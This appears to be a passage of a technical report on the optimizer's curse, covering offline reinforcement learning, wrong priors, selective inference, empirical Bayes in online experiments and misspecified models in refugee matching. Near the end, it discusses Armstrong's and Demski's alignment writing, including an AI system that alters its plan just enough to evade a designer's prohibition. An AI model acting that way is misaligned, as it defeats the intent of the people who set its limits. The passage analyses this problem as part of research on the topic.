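| Benchmark | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit, robot manipulation (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
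| AntMaze, navigation (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At 0.9, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets, where the planner's estimated values were far above what it earned. At 1.0, simulations were much longer than usual in this field. On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of simulation length was between 64 and 512 steps. The networks also needed layer normalisation, which limits how far each prediction can move. In the example shown, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps without it.

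This does not contradict the finding of Arumugam and colleagues that planners with limited data do better with a shorter horizon, because their planners did this by giving less weight to later rewards. A planner that cuts its simulations short still gives later rewards their full weight, but takes them from the value estimate instead of the model. Ni and colleagues also recommend a lower discount factor as a remedy for overestimation.

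### How NEUBAY compared with other methods

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. Its overall score on each of the four benchmarks was below that of the best competing method the researchers cite. The difference was small on D4RL locomotion (80.1 against 83.6) and large on AntMaze (28.8 against 64.9).

It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies. On datasets from moderately good policies, it was among the best on 5 of the 7 with fairly varied behavior, but on only 3 of the 15 with a narrow range of behavior.

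The researchers also tested a version without memory, which can't adapt to what it learns during an episode. Removing memory lowered the average score from 43.2 to 1.3 on the AntMaze tasks with scores above zero, but only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion. On NeoRL, the average rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8.

### Honest uncertainty or an approximation

These results are better evidence about ensembles of neural networks than about correct probabilities. The researchers trained 128 networks on the same data from different random starting weights, kept the 100 that best predicted held-out data, and gave them equal probability, without specifying a prior. In the bandit example, the records contain no information about arm 1, so the spread of the ensemble's predictions for that arm comes entirely from the networks' design and starting weights and would be calibrated only by coincidence.

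Performance depends on the quality of the approximation. The average score on D4RL locomotion was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20, and 65.9 with 5.

If the posterior were right and the planner could optimise fully, penalising uncertain actions could never raise the average return over the possible worlds. A penalty may still help on a single dataset, such as hopper-medium, where it raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. This suggests that the ensemble was overconfident there. Over all 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, though, small penalties left the average score almost unchanged at 79.8 and 80.4, and the largest lowered it to 57.4, so the ensemble doesn't seem to have been overconfident in general.

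NEUBAY also departs from the pure objective by using the lower of two estimates to train its value estimate, a standard technique against overestimation that can introduce slight pessimism. The researchers found that this choice played only a secondary role.

Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, and reported the best result. A planner limited to fixed records couldn't do this. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the reported score. The competing methods were tuned in the same way, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual scores. They list tuning without access to the true environment as future work.

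A direct test of whether a planner's uncertainty is calibrated would repeatedly draw the true environment from the planner's prior and compare the rewards it predicted with the rewards it received. The benchmarks instead use a few fixed simulated robots and mainly measure reward. The bandit experiment comes closer because it varied the reward probability of arm 1, but the researchers chose the five probabilities themselves instead of drawing them from the prior.

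### A guarantee that holds on average

In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) prove that planning from fixed data can work well without built-in pessimism. Their algorithm, PS-PO, repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy by one small step inside that model. Over many draws, every plausible model influences the policy in proportion to its probability.

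The guarantee requires only *partial coverage*: the records must include the situations and actions that some good policy would encounter, but not those of every possible policy. One measure of coverage is the ratio of how often a situation and action occur together under the good policy to how often they do in the records. If a pair makes up 10% of the policy's steps and 1% of the records, the ratio is 10. With partial coverage, PS-PO learns a nearly optimal policy from an amount of data that grows at a manageable rate with the complexity of the problem.

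Ni and colleagues point out that this analysis considers only policies that respond to the current state, while the best policy usually depends on the whole history. They derive a tighter bound on regret for policies with memory, assuming the posterior includes only models that fit the data best.

Uehara and Sun's guarantee holds on average over the prior. They say they give up a worst-case guarantee to avoid having to design a penalty. A policy that is nearly optimal on average can still do badly in some worlds, as does the specialist that the whole-class planner chooses over a safe plan worth only 2.

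## When the probabilities given to the models are wrong

The whole-class planner's gap averages zero only if its prior matches how often each model is true, and those frequencies are rarely known. A planner with the true model on its list may still overrate its plans if it gives the listed models the wrong probabilities.

Suppose the planner in the toy case gives model 1 a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1 after seeing some data. It chooses specialist 1 and predicts 7. If model 1 is true in only 40% of such cases, the specialist earns 4 on average. The gap is 3, and the planner also has a regret of 1, because the safe plan would have earned 5.

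If $q(m)$ is the planner's probability for model $m$ given the data and $p(m)$ is the right one, the average gap for the chosen plan is

$$\sum_{m}\big(q(m)-p(m)\big)\,V(\hat a,m).$$

The gap is positive when the chosen plan does well under models whose probabilities are too high. A search over many plans tends to find such plans, because the mistaken probabilities raise their predicted values.

### A prior that is too wide or too narrow

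In the earlier example with noisy estimates, the plans' true values have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 4. Each candidate model in that example is a complete list of the plans' true values, so a prior for the values is also a prior for the models. A normal prior doesn't rule out any list, so the true list is always among the candidates.

The right multiplier for a raw estimate is $B = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$. A planner that believes the true values have a variance of 4 will use $\hat B = 4/(4+4) = 0.5$ instead. If $x_{\max}$ is the highest raw estimate, the planner predicts $\hat B x_{\max}$ and gets $B x_{\max}$ on average, so

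$$E[\text{gap}] = (\hat B - B)\,E[x_{\max}].$$

The table gives this gap for four planners. The one that trusts its raw estimates is in effect using a prior of unlimited width.

| Number of plans | Highest raw estimate | Gap at face value | Gap if assumed variance is 4 | Gap if it is 1 (correct) | Gap if it is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 1.03 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 4.49 | 1.68 | 0 | −0.79 |
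| 1,000 | 7.25 | 5.80 | 2.17 | 0 | −1.02 |

The prior that is too wide removes five eighths of the face-value gap, regardless of the number of plans. The remaining gap still doubles as the number of plans increases from 10 to 1,000, so an imperfect prior reduces the curse but does not stop it from growing.

When the prior is too narrow, the chosen plan tends to turn out better than predicted, but the planner may also reject plans worth carrying out. Suppose a plan is worth carrying out only if its value exceeds 0.5. With ten plans, the planner that assumes a variance of 0.25 predicts only 0.20 for its best plan and would usually do nothing, although the plan is worth 0.69 on average.

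Mistakes about the errors matter in the same way. A planner with the right prior that believes the errors have a variance of 1 instead of 4 will also use a multiplier of 0.5. A mistake about the average of the true values is less serious in a large search, because its effect doesn't grow with the number of plans compared. If the planner thinks plans are worth 1 on average when they are worth 0, it overrates its choice by $(1-0.2)\times 1 = 0.8$ in a search of any size.

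All these planners choose the same plan, but a wrong prior can change the choice when some estimates are more accurate than others. Suppose plan A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1, and plan B has an estimate of 3.5 with an error variance of 4. Under the correct prior, the expected value is 1.0 for A and 0.7 for B. A planner that assumes a prior variance of 4 calculates 1.6 for A and 1.75 for B, so it chooses B and loses 0.3 on average.

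More data reduce the gap, though slowly at first. With ten plans and an assumed variance of 4, taking four times as many measurements of each plan reduces the gap from 1.03 to 0.65, and another fourfold increase reduces it to 0.24.

### How the plans are related

A planner can have the right prior for each plan and still be wrong about how the plans' values are related. Senn illustrates this with a group of chemically similar drugs. Each drug's value is the sum of a part common to the group, with variance $1-\gamma^2$, and an individual part, with variance $\gamma^2$. The drugs' values are unrelated if $\gamma^2$ is 1 and identical if it is 0, but the prior for any single drug has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whatever $\gamma^2$ is.

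Suppose the errors have a variance of 0.5, the best drug has an estimate of 3, and the others average 1. The table shows the best drug's posterior mean, calculated with Senn's formula.

| Individual variance $\gamma^2$ | 2 drugs | 5 drugs | 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one shared value) | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 (unrelated) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

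With 100 drugs, the estimates for the 99 drugs other than the top one show that the group's common value is about 1. If the drugs don't differ individually, the extra 2 in the top estimate is all error, and that drug is worth about 1 like the rest. A planner that treats the drugs as unrelated would predict 2 for it, twice the right figure.

Relations between plans can also raise the forecast. Here, the other drugs' results show that the group is better than the prior suggested. When $\gamma^2$ is 0.75, individual differences account for 60% of the variation between the estimates within the group, so about 1.2 of the extra 2 is real. Adding this to the common value of 1 gives a forecast of about 2.2.

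Senn finds this dependence on the prior disturbing. With one drug, $\gamma^2$ makes no difference, but as soon as there are two, the planner has to choose a value for it, and the choice may be crucial. A single group of drugs also provides little evidence about how much groups differ, so this part of the prior has to come from elsewhere.

### What the winner's own estimate leaves out

*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) extends Senn's model to errors that plans may share, for example when one mistaken model produces every estimate. Each plan's error has a total variance of $\sigma^2$. A fraction $\eta^2$ of this variance comes from errors that are independent across plans, and the rest comes from an error common to all of them.

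Suppose a planner looks only at the winner's own estimate and multiplies it by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which would be right for a plan picked in advance. Lu and Deng derive the resulting bias for each possible winning estimate. Averaged over all winning estimates, it comes to

$$\frac{\sigma^2(\eta^2-\gamma^2)}{(1+\sigma^2)\sqrt{\gamma^2+\sigma^2\eta^2}}\;c_n,$$

where $c_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ independent standard normal draws, or 1.54 for ten. The sign depends only on whether $\eta^2$ or $\gamma^2$ is larger. The table shows the average gap for ten plans and an error variance of 4.

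| True values | Errors | $\gamma^2$ | $\eta^2$ | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Independent | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Half the variance shared | Independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Unrelated | Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the variance shared | Half the variance shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrelated | Half the variance shared | 1 | 0.5 | −0.36 |

The planner overrates the winning plan when the plans are more alike than the errors in their estimates, because the winner probably came first by luck. If the errors are more alike than the plans, the planner underrates the winner, because an error shared by all the plans doesn't affect their ranking. In that case, the differences between the estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves.

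The bias also depends on how high the winning estimate is. In the case with half-shared values and independent errors, a winner with an estimate of 3.25 is worth 0.40 on average, while the simple multiplier gives 0.65. A winner with an estimate of only 1.5 is worth about −0.25, while the multiplier gives 0.30. When the winning estimate is this low, the other nine are even lower, which suggests that the whole group of plans is poor. The bias disappears for very high winning estimates.

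A planner that uses all ten estimates needs no correction for having picked the winner, because the estimates already show which plan won. Lu and Deng's formula for the posterior mean gives the weight of each estimate. When the values are half shared and the errors are independent, the winner's own estimate has a weight of 0.158 and each of the others has a weight of 0.047, because high estimates for the other plans suggest that the whole group is good. When the values are unrelated and the errors are half shared, the weights are 0.304 and −0.029, because high estimates for the other plans suggest that a shared error has raised every estimate. The weights are right only if the planner knows how closely the plans' values are related to one another and how closely their errors are.

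### The dispute over correcting for selection

Lu and Deng's result agrees with Dawid's claim that a posterior based on all the data needs no correction for selection. Several statisticians have argued that this isn't always true. They instead divide the posterior by $\varphi(\theta)$, the probability that a plan with true value $\theta$ gets selected, as in the earlier case of one change tested repeatedly.

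Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, points out that one can also read this adjustment as a change of prior, from $\pi(\theta)$ to $\pi(\theta)/\varphi(\theta)$. The new prior gives more weight to values that would rarely pass the selection. The dispute is therefore largely about which prior to use after selection. The answer depends partly on how the selected cases arose and how much real knowledge the original prior contains.

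Yekutieli argues from how the cases came about. His example of the resitting students showed that the adjustment is needed when one thing is retested until it passes. He applies this to a version of Senn's example with two unrelated drugs, estimates of 0 and 2, and an error variance of 4. The ordinary posterior mean for the better-looking drug is 0.4. He argues that each drug's effect is most likely a fixed constant, in which case the adjusted figure is 0.16.

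That lower figure, 0.16, would be right for researchers who retested the same two drugs until the second one won. It is too low for a planner that tests two drugs once and takes whichever comes out ahead. Over many such choices, with new drugs each time, the winners with these estimates are worth 0.4 on average. Every drug's effect is constant in both situations, and the forecasts should differ only because the researchers threw away their earlier results.

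The argument for an adjustment is stronger when the prior doesn't represent real knowledge. Many analysts use a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, because it seems neutral. The posterior mean is then the same as the raw estimate, so it doesn't correct for the curse. In Yekutieli's gene simulation, ranges based on a flat prior contained the true value for 95.1% of all the genes, as intended, but for only 65.4% of the most extreme ones. Ranges based on the right prior contained it for about 95% of those extreme genes.

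Dividing by the selection probability repairs some of this damage. The table shows posterior means for two of the selected genes.

| Raw estimate | Flat prior | Flat prior, adjusted for selection | Right prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.40 | 3.40 | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.48 | 4.59 |

The adjusted estimate is close to the right one for the gene that only just passed the threshold of 3.111. But the adjustment barely changes the estimate for the gene well above the threshold, although the right prior would lower it by a full point.

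The adjusted answer also depends heavily on the selection rule. Yekutieli's rule kept estimates above 3.111 or below −3.111. If it had kept only those above 3.111, the adjusted mean for the gene with an estimate of 3.40 would have been −2.87 instead of 1.88. The two rules differ only in how they treat large negative estimates, and this gene's estimate was positive.

*Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) explains why a wide prior isn't neutral when results are selected. Suppose researchers report a result only if it is above zero. The reported results are hardly biased if the true value is far above zero, because almost every result is reported, but they are much too high if the true value is near or below zero. A very wide prior gives little probability to values near zero, so an analyst who uses it in effect assumes that a positive result needs no downward correction.

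Rasines and Young also object to leaving out the adjustment when the prior is informative. In their example, the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the error variance is 0.2, and only positive results count. If the true value is −0.5, 13% of results are positive, and one can calculate that the unadjusted 90% ranges contain the true value in only about 57% of those cases. They acknowledge that the ranges are still right when averaged over the prior, but they think most Bayesians would find it too extreme for coverage to vary this much from one true value to another.

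They recommend the adjusted posterior because it is often unclear how a selected case arose, but they show that it overcorrects when combined with a flat prior. In a test with 20 observations, a threshold of zero and a true value of −0.5, the middle of the adjusted posterior fell below the true value in 75% of the selected cases, where 50% would be ideal. They propose a prior that gives more weight to values likely to pass the selection, which lowers the figure to about 54%.

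A planner that compares its plans once, keeps every estimate and has a sound prior should therefore follow Dawid and not adjust for selection, because adjusting would make its forecasts too low on average. If the planner has only a flat prior, the adjustment is a rough substitute for knowing how much plans of this kind differ, and finding that out would help more.

### Learning the prior from past decisions

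Companies that run thousands of online experiments can estimate how much the true effects of their plans vary. Each experiment shows a change to only some users and measures its effect. If past estimates have a variance of 5 and random error accounts for 4, the true effects have a variance of about 1. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because the prior is estimated from data.

Mudd and colleagues tested it at Meta on 167 experiments, each with about 940 units (individual users or clusters of users). They estimated the variance of the true effects from a separate collection of past experiments. Meta had rerun each of the 167 experiments on a new sample, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the second result.

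The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates and 1.121 for ordinary empirical Bayes, which applies the same prior to every experiment. Hybrid shrinkage, the paper's own method, reduced it to 1.012, which is 21% lower than the error of the raw estimates. The second results also contain random error, so no method could remove all of the remaining error.

This is good evidence of more accurate forecasts but weaker evidence about the optimizer's curse, because absolute error counts forecasts that are too low as well as too high. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues also reported that the 90% ranges contained the actual value 92% of the time for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. This suggests that selection had not badly distorted the raw estimates in this set.

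The hybrid method corrects a weakness of ordinary empirical Bayes, which discounted the most successful experiments too heavily. If a few changes have very large effects, a single normal prior will treat them as mostly luck. The hybrid method gives each experiment its own prior variance. With a prior mean of zero, it replaces the estimated variance $\tau$ with

$$\frac{x^2+\tau}{4},$$

where $x$ is the experiment's raw estimate. The larger the estimate, the wider the prior, and for extreme results the discount disappears.

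Mudd and colleagues also simulated several kinds of wrong prior. When true effects were larger on average than the prior implied, ordinary empirical Bayes discounted them too much and the hybrid method did better. With enough extreme effects, ordinary empirical Bayes did worse than the raw estimates. In another simulation, launches had to do well on two related measures, but the analyst looked at only one. Because the analyst ignored the good result on the other measure, ordinary empirical Bayes again gave forecasts that were too low. The hybrid method had less bias there but larger squared error.

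This robustness makes the predictions too high when the normal prior is right. In the example with noisy estimates, where $\tau$ is 1 and the error variance is 4, a plan that wins with an estimate of 3.44 has an expected value of 0.69, but the hybrid formula predicts 1.53. For a winning estimate of 7.25, typical of a search over 1,000 plans, it predicts 5.58 when the right figure is 1.45. A rule that trusts extreme results avoids discounting rare successes too heavily, but in a large search it also leaves most of the optimizer's curse uncorrected. Which effect matters more depends on whether extreme results are usually real.

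### A few results can spoil the prior

In *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes*, Burson and Kessler (2026) found that even thousands of experiments may not produce a reliable prior. They estimated the spread of true effects at Amazon separately for each half-year from 2023 to 2025. For one measure, the estimated standard deviation ranged from 0.016% to 0.900%. They think a few extreme results are a more likely cause than a fiftyfold change in the true effects.

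Such swings would make forecasts almost arbitrary. For an experiment whose estimate has a standard error of 0.05%, the company would keep 9% of the estimated effect under the lowest of those figures and more than 99% under the highest.

The standard method is fragile because each result affects the estimated variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the average. Burson and Kessler simulated 1,000 experiments in which the true effects and the errors both had a variance of 1, so the right multiplier was 0.5. When they replaced five of the results with 50, the estimated variance of the true effects rose more than tenfold, which puts the multiplier above 0.9 for all 1,000 experiments. Adding a prior on the variance, centred on the correct value, did little to prevent this.

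Their remedy is to give less weight to any result more than 15 standard deviations from what the estimated prior predicts. At Amazon this affected fewer than 0.1% of results, and the estimates for the unstable measure then stayed between 0.016% and 0.026%. In the simulation, with a limit of 10, the estimated variance still rose from 1 to about 3, which gives a multiplier of 0.75. They warn that the method doesn't necessarily recover the true variance, because an extreme result may be a data error or a real success, and a company running thousands of tests often can't tell which.

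Pooling past experiments also assumes that their true effects all come from one distribution. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) criticises standard empirical Bayes for making this assumption, which is often false. Suppose half the experiments come from a cautious team, whose true effects have a variance of 0.25, and half from a bolder team, whose true effects have a variance of 1.75. With an error variance of 4, the pooled multiplier is 0.2, but the correct multipliers are 0.06 for the cautious team and 0.30 for the bolder one. A company using the pooled multiplier would overrate the cautious team's winners and underrate the bolder team's.

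### What a one-off planner lacks

If a planner facing a single decision has only ten plans to choose from, it can't estimate the prior well from them. When the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, the estimate of the true values' variance has a standard error of about 2.4. Nearly four times in ten, the estimate is zero or below, which would suggest that the plans all have the same true value. With 1,000 unrelated plans, the standard error falls to about 0.22.

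Berman and colleagues mention this problem in their version of Smith and Winkler's correction, which moves each estimate toward the average of all the estimates. They add that the correction can undervalue a plan that is far better than the rest. For example, if nine plans are worth 0, one is worth 10, and the error variance is 4, the correction would typically value the best plan at about 7.4.

Random assignment in online experiments also lets a company calculate how large the errors in each estimate are likely to be. A planner that gets its estimates from a model usually can't do this, because much of the error comes from the model itself. To estimate the errors, it would need a record of what the model predicted for similar past plans and what happened. The record would also have to include plans the planner considered and rejected, or allow for their absence.

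Without such a record, the planner has to choose a prior by judgment, but can still check how much the choice matters. In the ten-plan example, a winning estimate of 3.44 leads to a forecast of 0.20, 0.69 or 1.72 for an assumed prior variance of 0.25, 1 or 4, respectively.

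## When the true model is not among the candidates

A planner that gives its candidate models the wrong probabilities can improve those probabilities by collecting more data. If the true model isn't among the candidates, more data may not help, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the candidates.

Suppose plan T yields 6 and plan S yields 5 under every candidate model. In 20% of such decisions, the true model is one the planner left out, under which T yields −10 and S still yields 5.

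| Plan | Every listed model | Omitted model | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6 | −10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The planner chooses T and predicts 6, but gets $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 2.8$ on average. The gap is 3.2, and the regret is 2.2 because S would have earned 5.

The listed models agree about both plans, so the planner predicts 6 for T whatever prior or posterior it assigns to them. Past results of S don't help correct this prediction, since S yields 5 whichever model is true.

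Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the truth is an omitted model, and let $W(a)$ be the average value of plan $a$ under the omitted models. If the listed models have the right probabilities relative to each other, the average gap is

$$\epsilon\,\big(\hat v(\hat a) - W(\hat a)\big).$$

For T this is $0.2 \times 16 = 3.2$. Because the possible loss is so large, S is the better plan once the omitted model's probability exceeds 1/16.

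An omitted model can also cause regret without a gap between predicted and actual value. Suppose the alternative to S is a plan U that yields 4 in every listed model and 20 in the omitted one. U yields 7.2 on average, but the planner chooses S, correctly predicts a value of 5, and gives up 2.2 on average.

### Why searching makes it worse

The planner passes over a plan when a listed model reveals its weakness and lowers its score, but a plan whose weakness appears in none of the listed models keeps its high score.

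Suppose there are 100 plans. Fifty are cautious and yield 5 in every model. The other fifty each skip a precaution, so they yield 6 if nothing goes wrong and −10 in the 20% of cases where the precaution was needed. The planner's models include the danger for 45 of these risky plans, so it correctly values them at 2.8. The models omit the danger for the other five, so it values them at 6.

A planner that picked a plan at random would overrate it by 0.16 on average, because five plans in 100 have a hidden weakness. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan always gets one of those five, and overrates it by 3.2 on average. Adding models to the list may not change this. If the planner had missed only one danger out of fifty, it would still choose the one plan exposed to that danger and overrate it by the same amount.

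### An accurate model that is wrong at the optimum

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case in which a model fits the data very well and still leads to the worst possible choice. The planner sets the strength of a treatment, $t$, anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a maximum $y_{\max}$ at strength $t_0$, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at full strength. The planner has unlimited data from treatments chosen at random, but its model class contains only straight lines through zero. The best-fitting line has a slope of

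$$\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

A rising line is highest at full strength, so the planner sets $t = 1$. It predicts an outcome equal to the slope, but the actual outcome is 0.

If the maximum is 10 and occurs at a strength of 0.99, the planner predicts 9.95, almost exactly what the best treatment would deliver. The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes and is badly wrong only for the strongest 1% of treatments, but the planner chooses the strongest one.

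Bastani and colleagues count this model as calibrated because it is so accurate. It isn't calibrated by a strict definition, since treatments above 0.99 have predicted outcomes of about 9.9 but true outcomes that average 5. An ordinary check could easily miss this because the predictions average 9.45 and the outcomes 9.09 across the strongest tenth of treatments.

A planner that averages over every possible slope would fail in the same way. If it treats deviations from the line as normally distributed errors, its posterior will concentrate on the best-fitting slope as data accumulate, so it will also predict 9.95 and get 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data produces the same line, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

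The researchers acknowledge that real outcomes rarely collapse after a tiny change in treatment. They needed the collapse because their example has only one variable. With many variables, a model can be wrong in many more places without losing much overall accuracy.

### The same failure with the true model on the list

One response is to use a more flexible model. Flexible models need *regularisation*, which pulls their parameters toward zero or toward simpler patterns so that they don't fit noise. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation can create a false gain even when the true model is among the candidates.

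In their example, an agency sends refugees to location A or location B. Each refugee has one characteristic, $x$, which averages zero. In both places the outcome is $bx$ plus random noise, so no assignment is better than any other. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the records show how $x$ affects outcomes there but contain very little evidence about its effect in A.

The planner uses ridge regression, which penalises large parameters. The model has one parameter for the effect of $x$ everywhere and another for its additional effect in B. The records show only that the two add up to $b$, so the penalty splits $b$ evenly between them. The model therefore correctly predicts $bx$ in B but wrongly predicts $bx/2$ in A. When $x$ is negative, A looks better than it is, and the planner sends exactly those refugees there. It predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero.

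This is a case of a wrong prior, because ridge regression gives the same estimates as a Bayesian analysis with a normal prior centred on zero. Under that prior, a world in which $x$ matters only in B is just as likely as the real one. In that world, the same model would underrate the same assignment by $0.2b$. The errors cancel across the two worlds, but that doesn't help an agency in the real one.

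### How common the practice is

To find out how often researchers rely on such predictions, Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimate a model, use it to choose a policy and report an improvement. A keyword search returned 875 papers. A language model used the titles and abstracts to narrow these to 111, and the team read those and kept 55.

Of the 55 papers, 53 used a model to calculate what their policy would achieve, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Twenty-five papers defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, 19 by citing its stability and seven by citing its calibration. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none accounted for the search for a policy.

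The survey covers only papers from one journal that claim an improvement, so the share may be lower elsewhere. It also measures how many results are exposed to the problem, not how many are wrong.

### A simulation in which no assignment could help

Refugee matching is one of the best-known uses of this approach. Agencies place refugees in towns around a country, and researchers have proposed using past records to place people where they are most likely to find work. Published estimates of the increase in employment range from 22% to 75%.

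Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American setting, with 43 locations and realistic characteristics for the refugees. They set each refugee's chance of finding work to the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the place. If two refugees swap places, one gains as much as the other loses, so when every location is full, every assignment gives the same expected employment rate.

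The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to place 1,000 more. Gradient-boosted decision trees, the kind of model used in the best-known proposal, predicted a gain of around 60%. The other two types of model predicted smaller gains. The researchers warn against ranking the three, because the order changed in other versions of the simulation.

The next test was whether models trained on resampled data would expose the error. For a regression that could not represent the true pattern, the false gain was at least as large as before. For boosted trees, it shrank but stayed large. For random forests, it nearly disappeared in this set-up but remained sizable in others.

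The simulation shows that this way of evaluating a policy can produce a large estimated gain when there is no real gain, so a reported gain is weak evidence by itself. It doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. It also doesn't isolate misspecification, because only the regression clearly had the wrong form, and the other models were affected by noise and regularisation.

### What the real records showed

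Before publishing their critique, Bastani and colleagues sent it to the researchers behind the refugee proposals. One group responded with new estimates, published in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026).

They used the fact that the agency's past placements were close to random. Some refugees happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and their actual employment shows how well the algorithm does. The simplest method uses only these refugees and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. Another starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the model's errors on these refugees. The table shows the estimated gain in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for one analysis of each dataset. Actual employment was about 34% in both datasets.

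| Method | Original data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions alone | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Actual outcomes alone | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Predictions corrected by outcomes | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results, and their estimates give this some support. When they used outcomes alone, the gain was positive in all ten of their analyses, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. But the intervals are wide, and both of the intervals in the table for the original data include zero. The ten analyses also reuse many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A real gain seems likely, but its size is still uncertain.

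They suggest that regularisation may have protected them. If their models captured which refugees do well where but understated the differences, the predictions for the chosen placements would have been too low. In the ridge regression example, regularisation made the predictions too high instead. The direction of the error depends on the true model. One set of their models was Bayesian, and they note that its estimates are reliable only if the prior is reasonable.

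### Whether a mixture of wrong functions is safer

Researchers who study how to give goals to an AI system have had a similar dispute about averaging. The dispute starts from *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The optimizer's curse is one instance of this law.

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) considers a system whose designers tell it to avoid some outcome. The system may change its plan just enough to avoid that outcome. Armstrong argues that the system can avoid this problem by treating the instruction as evidence about what the designers want, provided that it correctly models their uncertainty and overconfidence.

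Demski (2019) disagrees in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, though he once made a similar claim himself. The two are arguing about uncertain goals. Each of their hypotheses is a *utility function*, which assigns a value to every outcome, and the system doesn't know which one is right. In this report's planning problem, the goal is known but the world is uncertain. The weighted average is calculated the same way in both cases, so some of the arguments apply here too.

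Demski first argues that a weighted average of slightly wrong functions is also slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, but a strong enough search should still find the places where it fails.

For world models, this happens with plan T. Every listed model gives the wrong value for T, and so does their average. But the argument fails when the list contains the true model and the probabilities are right, because the errors in the weighted average then cancel out, whichever plan the planner picks. Demski accepts this, writing that maximising the average is the best strategy if the true function is a draw from the planner's distribution.

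The dispute therefore depends on *realizability*, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Demski thinks this assumption is unrealistic because the planner is a small part of the world and can't hold a complete description of it. The objection applies at least as strongly to world models as to goals.

### Calibration as a separate demand

Demski also wants the planner to be calibrated, which Bayesian averaging doesn't guarantee. If the true model isn't among the candidates, a Bayesian planner can keep making the same error indefinitely.

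Suppose the planner chooses T repeatedly, and its candidate models allow for large random losses around an average of 6. It will treat every −10 as bad luck and keep predicting 6, while its results average 2.8. A simple rule that compared past predictions of 6 with the actual results would lower the forecast to 2.8, and the planner would switch to S. This rule would work without any hypothesis about why T fails. Some learning methods achieve this kind of calibration without assuming that any hypothesis is true.

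### How much weight the truth needs

Demski worries that the planner may sacrifice the true utility function even when it is on the list. Suppose every utility function runs from 0 to 1, and the true one has weight $w$. One plan may score 1 on all the wrong functions and 0 on the true one, for a weighted average of $1-w$. Another may do the reverse, for an average of $w$. The planner takes the first plan whenever $w$ is below one half, so the true function is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its weight is above one half.

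The guarantee grows slowly above that point. If some plan scores 1 on the true function, the chosen plan must average at least $w$, so its score $u$ on the true function satisfies

$$w u + (1-w) \ge w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \ge \frac{2w-1}{w}.$$

A weight of 0.6 guarantees a score of at least 1/3, and a weight of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.89. These are worst-case scores. Demski expects plausible functions to overlap because they all had to fit the same evidence, so a plan that does well on the others will rarely be terrible on the true one.

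The one-half threshold is less alarming for world models than for hypotheses about goals. If the probabilities are right, a chosen plan that does badly under one model does well enough under the others to be the best on average, and the forecast already includes the bad cases. Data can also raise the true model's weight, because world models make predictions that the planner can check. A system can't check a hypothesis about goals by observing the results of its plans unless someone tells it how good those results are.

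### Armstrong's reply

In a comment on Demski's post, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary. He proposes defining the right utility function as the result of a procedure for working out human preferences, so that a large enough set of functions must include it. A planner can't do the same for world models, because it can't define what the world is like.

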